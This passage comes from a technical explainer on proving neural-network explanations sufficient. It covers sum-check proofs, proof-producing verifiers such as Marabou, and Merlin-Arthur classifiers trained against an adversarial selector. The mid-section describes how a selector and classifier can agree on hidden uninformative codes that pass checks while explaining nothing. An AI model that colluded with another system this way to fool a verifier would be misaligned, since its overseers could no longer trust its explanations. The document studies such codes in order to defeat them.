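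Two different lines cross at most once, so each random draw helps the prover with probability at most 1/101. With the lines above, the prover fools the verifier only if the first draw is 0 or the second is 1. Whatever lines the prover sends, the chance of fooling the verifier is below 2/101, about 2%. Replacing 101 with a prime near 2^61 lowers it to less than one in 10^18.

If the feature set is sufficient, an honest prover always passes the verifier's checks. For the set {1,2}, x2 is fixed at 1, so the polynomial is zero everywhere and every check succeeds.

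With m variables, the protocol takes m rounds. The prime has to be larger than the number of completions, because otherwise a nonzero count that is a multiple of the prime would look like zero. For a network with hidden layers, each intermediate bit that the network computes can become an extra variable. The polynomial then gets one more factor for each logical step, equal to 1 if the step is right and 0 if not. Each completion has only one correct setting of the extra bits, so the count stays the same. The verifier still evaluates the polynomial only once, at the random point, which takes time polynomial in the size of the network. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, similarly gets the proof for coNP from a proof for counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

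### The honest prover's work

The obstacle is the amount of computation the prover must do. To write down the correct function in the first round, the prover has to add up the polynomial over all completions. With m open binary features, this takes about 2^m evaluations, and the later rounds together take about as many again. Brute force would need 2^m runs of the network, so the protocol shifts the work from the recipient to the prover without reducing it. For a picture with 734 open pixels, this computation is infeasible.

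A solver can sometimes establish that there are no counterexamples without checking every completion. This doesn't help the prover much, because the verifier's random numbers lead to sums that the solver never computed. For example, the formula "x and not x" is never true, so its polynomial x(1 − x) is 0 at both 0 and 1. But at x = 5 the polynomial is −20, and the prover would have to supply values like that.

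*A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck* describes this as a general problem. The prover in an interactive proof needs only polynomial memory but may need more than polynomial time, even if the claim is easy to decide. Much recent work therefore concerns claims about demanding but feasible computations, where the prover's extra work can be bounded.

### Why one message can't cover every case

A recipient who gets an explanation usually gets one message and has no chance to ask questions. The class MA, for Merlin-Arthur, describes this situation. Galanaki (2012), in *Short Interactive Proofs*, gives the definition: for a true claim, some message makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3, and for a false claim, the verifier rejects every message with probability at least 2/3. The verifier tosses coins only after the message arrives. (Merlin-Arthur classifiers borrow the name, but they answer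 a different question.)

Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved in 1987 that if every coNP claim had a proof with a constant number of rounds, the hierarchy of classes above NP would collapse. Smallest sufficient reasons illustrate why. If a prover could prove the sufficiency of any sufficient set in a constant number of rounds, it could also prove that a decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features. It would send the set and then prove that it is sufficient, which adds only one message.

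As Wu explains, any proof with public coin tosses and a constant number of rounds can be reduced to a single exchange, in which the verifier sends random bits and the prover replies. Every question with such a proof lies in Π₂ᵖ, the class of complements of Σ₂ᵖ problems. The question about k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so if it had such a proof, Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ would be equal, as would all the higher classes. This result does not apply to the sum-check protocol, because its number of rounds grows with the number of variables.

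The theorem rules out short messages for every case, but a long message can still save the recipient a lot of computation. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) gives a one-message proof for the values of a polynomial at many points. Checking the message takes little more time than reading the points and evaluating the polynomial once.

We can count counterexamples this way by splitting the open features into two halves. One large polynomial adds up the counterexamples over all settings of one half, and the prover supplies the polynomial's values for all settings of the other half. With 40 open features, each half has about a million settings, so the recipient does about a million steps, multiplied by factors for the size and degree of the original polynomial. Brute force takes about a trillion runs, and the prover still has to do that many.

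### Proofs written by solvers

In practice, people who want certainty about a network use programs such as Marabou. These programs are called neural network verifiers, but "solver" is less confusing here because they act as the prover in a prover-verifier setting. To test whether a set is sufficient, the solver lets each open feature take any value in an interval and searches for a completion with a different output. If the solver reports that none exists, the recipient has to trust a large program that may have bugs and that rounds its numbers.

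Isac, Barrett and colleagues made Marabou write a proof in that case. A small network can illustrate what the proof contains. It returns 1 when x1 + relu(x2 + x3) − 2·relu(x2 + x3 − 1) is at least 0.5. With binary features, it returns 1 when feature 1 is on or exactly one of features 2 and 3 is on. If feature 1 is on, {1} should be a sufficient reason.

Let s be x2 + x3, which lies between 0 and 2 when both features range from 0 to 1. The first relu is then just s. Let h be the second one, relu(s − 1). A counterexample needs 1 + s − 2h to be below 0.5, so 2h must be greater than s + 0.5. A solver that only has the linear conditions "h is at least 0, at least s − 1 and at most 1" can't rule this out, since s = 0 and h = 1 meet all of them. But no input produces these values, because relu(−1) is 0. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases:

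- If s is at most 1, then h = 0, and a counterexample needs 0 to be greater than s + 0.5. But s is at least 0.
- If s is at least 1, then h = s − 1, and a counterexample needs s to be greater than 2.5. But s is at most 2.

The proof is a tree with one split and two leaves, and it covers infinitely many inputs. In general, each leaf holds a list of multipliers for the network's linear equations. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds them up and confirms that the result is impossible within the known bounds. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a list exists whenever linear conditions contradict each other. The check involves no search, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking one list takes time linear in the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the numbers.

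The length of the proof depends on the number of leaves, which can double with every ReLU unit that the solver has to split. Isac and colleagues tested their method on four safety properties for each of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of the 180 combinations. The proofs had 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per proof on average, while the worst case for 300 units is 2^300 leaves. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average.

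The check failed on 77 leaves. The solver cvc5, which has more reliable arithmetic, took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that there was no counterexample, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of its proofs were not.

### Making the proofs shorter

Proofs of this type can fill a computer's memory. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that much of a proof consists of lemmas, which are tighter bounds on single units that the solver derives but often doesn't need. Their program works backwards from each leaf and keeps only the lemmas behind the bounds that the leaf uses. It then removes any of these that the contradiction doesn't require. For example, a leaf reaches a contradiction if the upper bound on its sum is negative, so if that bound is −2 and one lemma accounts for −1 of it, the contradiction still holds without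 that lemma.

| Networks | ReLU units | Proof size, before and after | Checking time, before and after | Solving time, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s | 0.55 s → 0.58 s |
| Text classification | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | 14.7 s → 14.9 s |
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66 s → 7.8 s | 266 s → 295 s |
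| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |

Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas, and all values are averages over the queries that every version of the program solved. For the digit networks, checking the original proof took longer than finding it, so a recipient would have saved time by running the solver instead. After shortening, checking took about a sixth of the solving time.

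The averages leave out the hardest queries. On collision avoidance, the original program ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 queries. The version in the table still ran out on 11 and hit a five-hour limit on 21 more. The digit queries also test only whether small changes to the pixels can alter the output. Under the strict definition, a short sufficient reason leaves hundreds of pixels free to take any value, so more units are undecided and the tree is probably much larger.

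### Who checks the checker

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote Marabou's checker in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that a leaf that passes the check has no solution, that each split covers both cases of the ReLU unit, and that all eight of Marabou's rules for tightening bounds are valid. They left for later the proof that these parts together make the checker correct. The new checker, which uses exact arithmetic, averaged 106 seconds on 90 queries about a small robot-navigation network, while the original averaged 0.05 seconds.

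A solver can also write its proofs in a standard format that an independent checker already supports. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that uses Alethe, a format from general-purpose logic solvers. More than 99% of its proofs passed the check. The solver marks any step it can't justify as a hole in the proof. It gave one wrong answer in the tests, and the proof showed which steps could have caused the error.

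Even a perfect proof checker would miss errors from two sources. Marabou and PICID simplify the problem before they start recording the proof, so nothing certifies the simplification. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers.

### Bounds without case splits

Many true claims can be proved without a tree. In the small network, the crudest method bounds each term separately. Since s is at least 0 and h is at most 1, the total 1 + s − 2h is at least −1. This bound is below 0.5, so the method can't determine whether {1} is sufficient.

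A slanted bound works better. As s goes from 0 to 2, relu(s − 1) goes from 0 to 1 and never rises above the straight line between these points, so h is at most s/2. The total is then at least 1 + s − s = 1, which is above 0.5, so the set is sufficient. Methods such as CROWN compute bounds like this through every layer of a large network. They are sound but incomplete: a "sufficient" result is always right, but a failure to prove sufficiency doesn't show that the set is insufficient.

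*TorchLean* (2026) brings these methods into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. It includes interval bounds and a proof that they are sound. For the tightest bounds it uses outside solvers, which don't have to be trusted because a small checker tests the certificates they export.

Deletion can use incomplete bounds and still give a sufficient set, as long as it keeps every feature that the checker can't prove irrelevant. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses such bounds to discard irrelevant features without testing the features in a fixed order. The resulting set may contain features that a complete solver would drop, so *FAME* uses adversarial attacks to bound how far the set can be from a minimal explanation. The paper reports smaller explanations and shorter running times than VERIX+, an earlier tool, on medium-sized and large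 networks.

Another way to save work is to prove the claim for a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) builds one for each sufficiency query by merging neurons. The smaller network returns a range that contains the original network's output, so if the whole range leads to the same class, the set is sufficient for the original network too. A recipient would then need a proof about the small network and a proof that it covers the large one. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) give the first method for producing the second proof in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, and they describe the work as preliminary.

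### Attaching a proof to an explanation

A supplier could combine these parts. If deletion produced a set of 20 features, they could send a proof tree showing that the set is sufficient and 20 witnesses, one for each feature, showing that none can be dropped. Deletion may have involved hundreds of successful checks, but the recipient needs only the proof from the last one, because it was about the final set.

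Work on certified explanations began with models much simpler than neural networks. According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), the initial work, by Aurélie Hurault and Joao Marques-Silva, covered only monotone classifiers and left certificates for other models to future research. Monotone classifiers are a natural place to start because the check is simple. Marques-Silva describes an algorithm that keeps two inputs, one with every unfixed feature at its lowest value and the other with every unfixed feature at its highest. If the classifier gives both the same output, it gives that output for every input between them.

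For neural networks, the recipient also needs the weights to check a proof tree, and a bank may not want to reveal them. *ExpProof* (2025) keeps the weights secret with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check that a computation is correct without seeing the data behind it. The model's owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties them to one set of weights. With each explanation, they then send a proof that they ran the agreed algorithm on those weights.

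This is feasible because the claim is about a computation the owner has carried out, not about every completion. But *ExpProof* uses LIME, so the proof guarantees only that LIME produced the explanation, and LIME's explanations are often not sufficient.

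## Training a classifier with a helpful and a hostile feature selector

Proofs that selected features are sufficient are long because they must cover every way of filling in an input's remaining features, for a network that is already trained. A Merlin-Arthur classifier instead uses a network, called Arthur, that is trained to classify an input from a few selected features without seeing the rest. The claim also changes to one about the data, that inputs containing the same features usually belong to the same class. The features' precision is the probability that another input containing them belongs to the same class.

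A set of features can have high precision without being a sufficient reason. In the running example, suppose the output is always the true class and (1,0,0) never occurs in the data. Feature 1 alone then has precision 1, although it isn't a sufficient reason. Conversely, a sufficient reason has low precision if the network is often wrong on inputs that contain it.

In simple data, we can measure precision by finding all the inputs that contain the features and counting their classes. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, point out that in complex data, a feature set large enough to indicate the class will probably occur in only one input. We could instead fill in the missing features with a generative model, but that model may have learned the same bias as the classifier. For example, if every ship in the training data is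 on water, the model will paint water around a selected ship. A classifier that only detects water will then correctly answer "ship", and it will seem to have relied on the ship itself.

The Merlin-Arthur classifier needs no model of the data. Wäldchen and colleagues compare it to ordinary training, which isn't guaranteed to work in advance but produces a classifier whose accuracy we can measure. For the Merlin-Arthur classifier, we instead measure two rates, completeness and soundness, which give a lower bound on precision under further assumptions.

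### Learning to select features

The design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), in which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained two networks together on beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. The first selects words from a review, and the second predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. The training data had no labels showing which words were important. The training loss is the squared error of the predicted rating, plus penalties for each selected word and for each switch between selected and unselected words. These penalties favour short phrases.

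For ratings of a beer's appearance, the first network selected 14% of the words. Of these, 96% were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for a baseline that used attention weights.

The second network's accuracy doesn't prove that the selected words are informative, even though that network sees only those words. The first network reads the whole review, so its choice of words can carry information that the words themselves don't contain.

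### How the two networks can agree on a code

In a simple example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019), the selector sends the first word of a text if the class is 0 and the last word if it is 1. The classifier can tell which one it received, so it is always right and the selection is as short as possible, even though the word explains nothing about the class.

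Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky are equally common in both classes, but Merlin, the helpful selector, sends only the sea from boat pictures and only the sky from island pictures, so Arthur learns to answer "boat" for sea and "island" for sky. Turan adds in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* (2023) that a picture with sea is a boat picture half the time in the original data, but always in the masked data that Arthur sees.

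Training can produce such codes without anyone intending them. Yu and colleagues tested a selector that first predicts the class from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose words. For a review that compared a beer to swamp water, it selected a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice. Knowing the class makes the problem worse, because the selector then only has to signal the class. Wäldchen and colleagues found that Merlin and Arthur, trained on handwritten digits without an opponent, kept their error low while exchanging uninformative features.

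To fix this, Yu and colleagues add a third network that is trained to predict the class from the words left out. The selector learns to make this network do badly, so it can't leave out the informative words. For the swamp-water review, the model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

This blocks the first-word code, but Wäldchen and colleagues show that others survive. Their counterexample uses "The" as a secret sign for negation. The following version has four reviews and treats words as features regardless of their position:

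| Review | Class | Words sent | Words left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | positive | good | The, film, was |
| The film was not good | negative | The, good | film, was, not |
| The film was bad | negative | bad | The, film, was |
| The film was not bad | positive | The, bad | film, was, not |

The classifier can learn the code and classify all four reviews correctly. Each set of words left out occurs once in each class, so the third network can only guess. But the words sent are also uninformative, because "good" alone, or "The" and "good" together, can be found in one positive and one negative review.

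### Adding a hostile selector

The Merlin-Arthur classifier adds Morgana, who selects features from the same input to make Arthur name a wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which of the two sent the features. In the boat and island example, this breaks the code in four steps:

1. Arthur answers "boat" for sea and "island" for sky, so Morgana sends the sky from a boat picture and he answers "island".
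2. To avoid being wrong, Arthur starts to answer "don't know" for sea and sky.
3. He can't tell Merlin's sea from Morgana's, so Merlin's code stops working.
4. Merlin switches to features that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as the boat itself.

Arthur needs the third answer. If he had to choose between "boat" and "island", he would give one of them when shown only the sea, and Morgana could mislead him by sending the sea from a picture of the other class. The table compares four rules for Arthur, assuming that every picture contains both sea and sky and that Merlin plays as well as the rule allows.

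| Arthur's rule | Merlin gets the right answer | Morgana fails on boat pictures | Morgana fails on island pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Boat" for sea, "island" for sky | always | never | never |
| "Boat" for a boat, "island" for anything else | always | never | always |
| "Don't know" for everything | never | always | always |
| "Boat" for a boat, "island" for an island, otherwise "don't know" | always | always | always |

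The completeness error is how often Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, so "don't know" counts as a failure. The soundness error is how often Morgana makes him name a wrong class, so "don't know" counts as a success. Neither rate means much alone, since the first rule in the table has no completeness error and the third has no soundness error.

Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness to robustness against adversarial attacks. Hiding part of an object shouldn't make a classifier label it as a different object. At worst, Morgana can hide the whole object, and then the classifier should output "don't know".

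Morgana also defeats the code in the film reviews. From "The film was good" she sends "The" and "good", which Arthur reads as negative, and she can fool him similarly on the other three reviews. But here Merlin has no perfect replacement for the code. Every word of "The film was good" also occurs in "The film was not good", so Morgana can send from the second review anything Merlin sends from the first. The best Arthur can do without being fooled is to classify "not" with "good" as negative and "not" with "bad" as positive, and answer "don't know" for the other two reviews, which gives him a completeness of 50%.

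### Earlier games with provers and verifiers

Chang, Zhang and colleagues had already used a hostile selector on text in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019). In their design, each class has its own verifier and two provers. One prover selects evidence for the class from texts that belong to it, and the other selects evidence for the same class from texts that don't. The verifier accepts or rejects the evidence. If every class's verifier rejects, the outcome corresponds to Arthur's "don't know".

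They proved that the provers' best strategy is to select features with high mutual information with the class, meaning features that remove much of the uncertainty about it. Wäldchen and colleagues list three limits of this result:

- It assumes that features occur independently of each other, which is rarely true of words or pixels.
- It lets a prover choose only one feature at a time, without regard to the features around it. (Chang and colleagues dropped this restriction in their experiments.)
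- It describes the best strategies but gives no measure of how informative the features are when the players fall short of them.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combines the two provers into one network, which produces evidence for a randomly chosen class. This network can reuse what it learns about one class for the others. But with ten classes, the chosen class is correct only a tenth of the time, so the trained system gives a valid classification only occasionally.

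The analysis covers equilibria with perfect completeness and soundness, in which no player gains by changing strategy. It assumes that a perfect strategy exists and that training finds it. No such strategy exists for the film reviews, or for many real problems when only a few features can be sent.

Another design could let Arthur see both selections at once, as in debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Wäldchen and colleagues show that a code could still work with this design. In their example, an input is a pair of numbers. The first class contains (1,2), (3,4), (5,6) and so on, and the second contains (3,2), (5,4), (7,6) and so on. Apart from the numbers at the ends, each number occurs once in each class, so a single number does not reveal the class.

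Merlin always sends the smaller number, and Arthur picks the pair with the largest sum that contains everything he has received. For (3,4), Merlin sends 3. The pairs with a 3 are (3,4) and (3,2), and Arthur correctly picks (3,4), whether Morgana adds 3, 4 or nothing. If Arthur saw only Morgana's number, she could send 4 and he would pick (5,4), which is in the other class. The Merlin-Arthur classifier therefore shows him one selection at a time.

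Wäldchen and colleagues' theory doesn't assume independent features, and selectors may look at the whole input before choosing. The players can also be far from perfect, because the bound uses their actual errors. But the bound also depends on two quantities, one measuring how features are correlated within each class and the other measuring how strong Morgana is compared with Merlin. The theorems cover only two classes, but the training works for any number. One Arthur handles all the classes, so the early layers of its network can learn shapes that several classes share.

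### The three losses

For each picture, Merlin and Morgana each choose a mask that shows at most k pixels. The remaining pixels get a random value or a fixed one, such as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the digit experiments. Filling in pixels can give a network inputs unlike any in its training data, but Arthur avoids this problem by training on masked pictures.

Arthur gives a probability to each class and to "don't know". Merlin's loss is −log(p_true), where p_true is the probability of the true class, so Merlin wants it to be small. Morgana's loss should depend on the total probability of the two acceptable answers:

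−log(p_dk + p_true)

Here p_dk is the probability of "don't know". Arthur wants this loss to be small and Morgana wants it to be large.

The published formula has its bracket in the wrong place. It is −log(p_dk) + p_true, which contradicts the aim stated beside it, because Arthur would then lower the loss by giving the true class less probability. An example with two answers shows the effect:

| p_true | p_dk | Probability of a wrong class | Intended loss | Loss as printed |
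|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.30 |

The first answer is clearly better, but the printed formula prefers the second.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, supports the corrected version. Its selectors choose among concepts, such as "small metal sphere", instead of pixels. Its formula for Morgana's loss looks different but is exactly equal to −log(p_dk + p_true). The formula takes the ordinary classification loss for whichever acceptable answer has the higher score and subtracts log(1 + e^−d), where d is the gap between the two scores. The two are equal because log(e^a + e^b) is the larger of a and b plus log(1 + e^−|a−b|).

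Arthur's loss is (1 − γ) times Merlin's loss plus γ times Morgana's. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much soundness matters compared with completeness.

To see its effect on the boat and island code, suppose the two classes are equally common, Merlin sends the sea from boat pictures, and Morgana sends it from island pictures. Let p be the probability Arthur gives to "boat" when he is sent the sea. The sea then contributes (1 − γ)·(−log p) + γ·(−log(1 − p)) to his loss, up to a constant factor. This is smallest at p = 1 − γ.

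With γ = 0, Arthur answers "boat" to the sea with certainty, so the code works. With γ = 0.75, he gives "boat" a probability of only 0.25. Merlin's loss for sending the sea is then 1.39, and he can reduce it to nearly 0 by sending the boat instead. If k is too small to show a recognisable boat, Merlin has nothing better to send, and "boat" remains Arthur's most likely answer to the sea as long as γ is below 0.5. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 to keep soundness high, while Turan and colleagues use values up to 0.5.

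### Training the three players

The training alternates between the players:

1. Train Arthur on full pictures, like an ordinary classifier.
2. Let Merlin and Morgana choose a mask for each picture in a batch.
3. Adjust Arthur to lower his loss on the masked pictures.
4. If the selectors are networks, hold Arthur fixed, adjust Merlin to lower Merlin's loss, and adjust Morgana to raise Morgana's.
5. After each pass through the data, train Arthur on the full pictures again, then return to step 2.

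Step 4 of the published algorithm also has a wrong sign. As printed, Morgana lowers her loss, which would make her a second helper. The text describes her as maximising it, as she does in Turan and colleagues' version.

A pixel is either in the mask or not, so training can't improve a mask by small adjustments. The selectors therefore give each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the k pixels with the largest values form the final mask. Turan and colleagues train the selectors using these values but train Arthur only on the final masks.

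Wäldchen and colleagues tried several types of selector. One is an optimiser that searches afresh for the best mask for each picture, taking up to 200 steps. Another is a U-Net, a network that assigns a value to every pixel. It takes longer to train but needs only one pass per picture afterwards.

Once Arthur is hard to fool, a Morgana network gets little useful feedback and its training diverges. If Arthur later develops a weakness, the network needs time to learn to exploit it, whereas an optimiser can find it immediately. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also paired a Merlin network with a Morgana optimiser.

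They also tried one network per class, each trained to convince Arthur that any picture belongs to its class. Merlin uses the network for the true class, and Morgana uses whichever of the others is most convincing. They expected this to make training more stable, since each network always has something to learn, but training was much less stable. They suggest that the networks may react too strongly when Arthur shifts between completeness and soundness, because each has to both help and fool him.

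Games with opposing goals are generally hard to train, and Arthur's balance between the two errors can drift from round to round. But the bound doesn't require the players to reach an equilibrium, so developers can save a version from any point in training and measure its errors on test data.

### Classifying a new input

After training, only Merlin selects features for a new input. Arthur uses them to either name a class or answer "don't know", and the recipient gets both the answer and the features. The developers still need Morgana to measure the soundness error.

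Merlin's loss depends on the true class, which is unknown for a new input. This isn't a problem in Turan and colleagues' version, because Merlin is a network trained to choose features from the input alone. An optimiser, however, has to search for features that support a particular class.

One solution is to run the search once for each class. Searching for evidence of a wrong class is Morgana's task, so these searches should usually fail if Arthur is sound. If the completeness error is 5% and the soundness error is 3%, then on at least 92% of inputs, only the search for the true class succeeds. This assumes that the searches are no better at fooling Arthur than the Morgana used to measure the soundness error.

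Another solution is to let an ordinary classifier guess the class from the whole input, as Yu and colleagues' label-aware selector does, and have Merlin search for evidence of that class. If the guess is wrong, Merlin, like Morgana, searches for evidence of a wrong class, and a sound Arthur will usually answer "don't know".

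## The lower bound on how informative the selected features are

Completeness and soundness errors measure how often Arthur answers correctly. A recipient also wants to know whether the set of features Merlin sends, called a certificate, would indicate the class to anyone who saw it. Wäldchen and colleagues give a lower bound on the precision of Merlin's certificates in terms of the two errors.

### From precision to information

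Average precision is the mean precision of Merlin's certificates over all inputs. Equivalently, it is the probability that two inputs have the same class, where the first is drawn at random and the second is drawn at random from the inputs that contain Merlin's certificate for the first.

To turn precision into information, we need entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If one of two classes has probability p, the entropy of the class is the binary entropy

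H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at 0.9, 0.08 at 0.99 and 0 at 1. The information a certificate gives about the class is the entropy of the class over all inputs, minus its entropy among the inputs that contain the certificate. Wäldchen and colleagues call this mutual information and prove that

average information ≥ entropy of the class − H(average precision).

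The inequality holds because H is concave, so the average of its values at several points is never more than its value at the average point. Suppose the classes are equally common, half the inputs get a certificate with precision 1, and the other half get a certificate with precision 0.8. The average precision is 0.9, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.53 bits. The true average is 0.64 bits, because the two entropies are 0 and 0.72 bits.

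The formula applies only to inputs that contain the certificate. Turan and colleagues read it as applying to mutual information in the usual statistical sense, which here would be the mutual information between the class and a yes/no variable that records whether an input contains the certificate. The formula is false for that quantity. Suppose a certificate occurs in 1% of inputs, all from the same one of two equally common classes. When the certificate is present, it determines the class and so provides 1 bit of information. But the variable is "no" for the other 99% of inputs, which reveals almost nothing about their class, so on average it provides only about 0.01 bits.

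Some certificates can be bad even when the average precision is high, and Lemma 2.6 limits how many. If the average precision is P, then for any δ above 0, a random input gets a certificate with precision of at least 1 − δ with probability at least 1 − (1 − P)/δ. For P = 0.94 and δ = 0.2, at least 70% of inputs get a certificate with precision of at least 0.8. This follows from Markov's inequality. The average shortfall from 1 is 0.06, and if more than 30% of inputs had a shortfall of 0.2 or more, the average would exceed 0.06. The bound weakens quickly as δ shrinks. With δ = 0.1, it guarantees a precision of at least 0.9 for only 40% of inputs.

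### A Morgana who misses nothing

The simplest guarantee assumes a perfect Morgana, who always fools Arthur if the input contains any certificate that would fool him. Merlin can use any strategy. Arthur fails on an input if he doesn't name the right class from Merlin's certificate, or if he names the wrong class from Morgana's. Let ε be the fraction of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails. By Theorem 2.7, we can remove at most a fraction ε of the inputs so that Merlin's average precision on the rest is exactly 1.

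The proof removes every input on which Arthur fails. Each remaining input y has a certificate z that makes Arthur name y's class. If an input x contains z but belongs to the other class, Morgana can send z from x and make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur fails on x, so x was removed. Every remaining input that contains z therefore has the same class as y.

This proof never uses the assumption that Arthur is the best one possible. Developers can therefore use the failure rate of the Arthur they trained in place of ε, as long as Morgana searches every certificate. This is feasible for small tables of data. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of the Census Income dataset, which has 14 features. If a certificate can have at most seven features, Morgana has 9,908 sets to try for each input. (They give 3,432, which counts only the sets of exactly seven.)

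### One fish or many fruit

The theorem would be more useful if it didn't require removing any data, but the average precision on the full data can be much lower than 1 − ε. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with an odd dataset of 14 pictures, which contains six different fish and six different fruits.

| Class | Pictures with one item | Crowded picture |
|---|---|---|
| One fish or many fruit | six, each with a different fish | one with all six fruits |
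| One fruit or many fish | six, each with a different fruit | one with all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish if the picture is from the "one fish or many fruit" class and a fruit if it is from the other class. He can't do this on the crowded pictures, so he sends any one item. Arthur takes a fish as evidence for "one fish or many fruit" and a fruit as evidence for "one fruit or many fish". He is wrong only on the two crowded pictures, and Morgana can fool him only on those two. So ε is 2/14, or 1/7.

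Yet each certificate has a precision of only 0.5. A trout, for example, occurs in two pictures of different classes, one with a single fish and the crowded picture of fish. Arthur does well because Merlin's choice of what to send carries information about the class, as it did in the code with sea and sky. Morgana could break that code on every picture, but here she can succeed only on the two crowded ones.

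Theorem 2.7 still holds. Once we remove the crowded pictures, a trout occurs only in the "one fish or many fruit" class, and every certificate has precision 1. But with those two pictures included, the certificates give no information about the class. Using more kinds of fish and fruit makes this worse. With 99 of each, ε is only 1%, and the precision is still 0.5.

### Asymmetric feature correlation

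The trick works because the fish are bunched together in one class and spread out in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this with the asymmetric feature correlation, written κ (kappa). To compute it:

1. Choose a class and a group of certificates.
2. Among the inputs of this class that contain at least one certificate from the group, find the share that contain a particular one. Find the same share in the other class, and divide it by the first share.
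3. Average this ratio over the inputs used for the chosen class. If an input contains several certificates from the group, use the largest ratio.
4. Repeat for all groups and both classes. The largest average is κ.

In the class "one fish or many fruit", six pictures contain a fish, and each fish occurs in 1/6 of them. In the other class, a single picture contains all the fish. The ratio for the group of all fish is 1 divided by 1/6, so κ is 6. In *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023), a similar dataset with four letters and four digits has a κ of 4. A group with only one certificate has a ratio of 1, so κ is never below 1.

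κ is also never larger than the greatest number of certificates that any one input contains. To see this, assign each input from step 3 its certificate with the largest ratio. If a certificate is assigned to 10% of these inputs, at least 10% contain it. Its contribution to the average is therefore at most the share of inputs in the other class that contain it. Adding up these shares over the whole group gives the average number of certificates from the group per input in the other class, counting only inputs that contain any. For the fish, this number is 6, so the limit is exact.

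Whether this limit is useful depends on what counts as a certificate. If Merlin has to send a rectangular cutout of fixed size, a picture contains about as many certificates as pixels. If he can send any ten pixels of a 784-pixel picture, there are about 2 × 10^22 certificates. In principle, κ can reach the limit. Suppose one class consists of all ten-pixel pictures with exactly five red pixels, and the other of a single all-red picture. There are 252 ways to choose five pixels, and each set of five red pixels occurs in one picture of each class, so κ is 252.

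### The bound for a realistic Morgana

For pictures, Morgana can't try every certificate. Theorem 2.11 allows a weaker Morgana and needs two more quantities.

The relative success rate α compares Morgana with Merlin. For each class, both of their success rates count only inputs that contain at least one certificate that Merlin sends from an input of that class and that makes Arthur name the class. Merlin's rate is how often he gets Arthur to name the class on such inputs from the class itself, and Morgana's is how often she gets Arthur to name it on such inputs from the other class. α is Morgana's rate divided by Merlin's, for whichever class gives the lower value. Morgana can use any certificate that fools Arthur, not just Merlin's. A perfect Morgana always succeeds on these inputs, so her α is at least 1.

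The class imbalance B is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller one. It is 1 for balanced classes.

Let c be the completeness error and s the soundness error, each measured on the class where it is higher. The theorem is then

average precision ≥ 1 − c − t / (1 − c + t/B), where t = κ·s/α.

The relative success rate is needed because a certificate can be much easier to find in one class than in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case in which the pictures of one class have k non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Each has a partner in the other class that contains the same k pixels and many other non-zero ones. Merlin sends the k pixels for a picture from the sparse class, and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for one from the other. Arthur always classifies the picture correctly by checking the total or counting the pixels.

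The k pixels have a precision of only 0.5, since they occur equally often in both classes. But to exploit this, Morgana has to find k pixels with the right total in a crowded picture, which is the NP-hard subset-sum problem. A practical Morgana could fail nearly every time, so the measured soundness error would be close to 0. Her α would also be close to 0, and dividing the soundness error by α cancels the apparent success.

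### The proof in steps

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose each class has 1,000 inputs, the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.01, κ is 10 and α is 1. The steps below are for one class, and the same steps apply to the other.

1. **Set aside Merlin's failures.** Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's certificate on at most 50 inputs. In the worst case, these certificates have precision 0, which lowers the average by at most 0.05.
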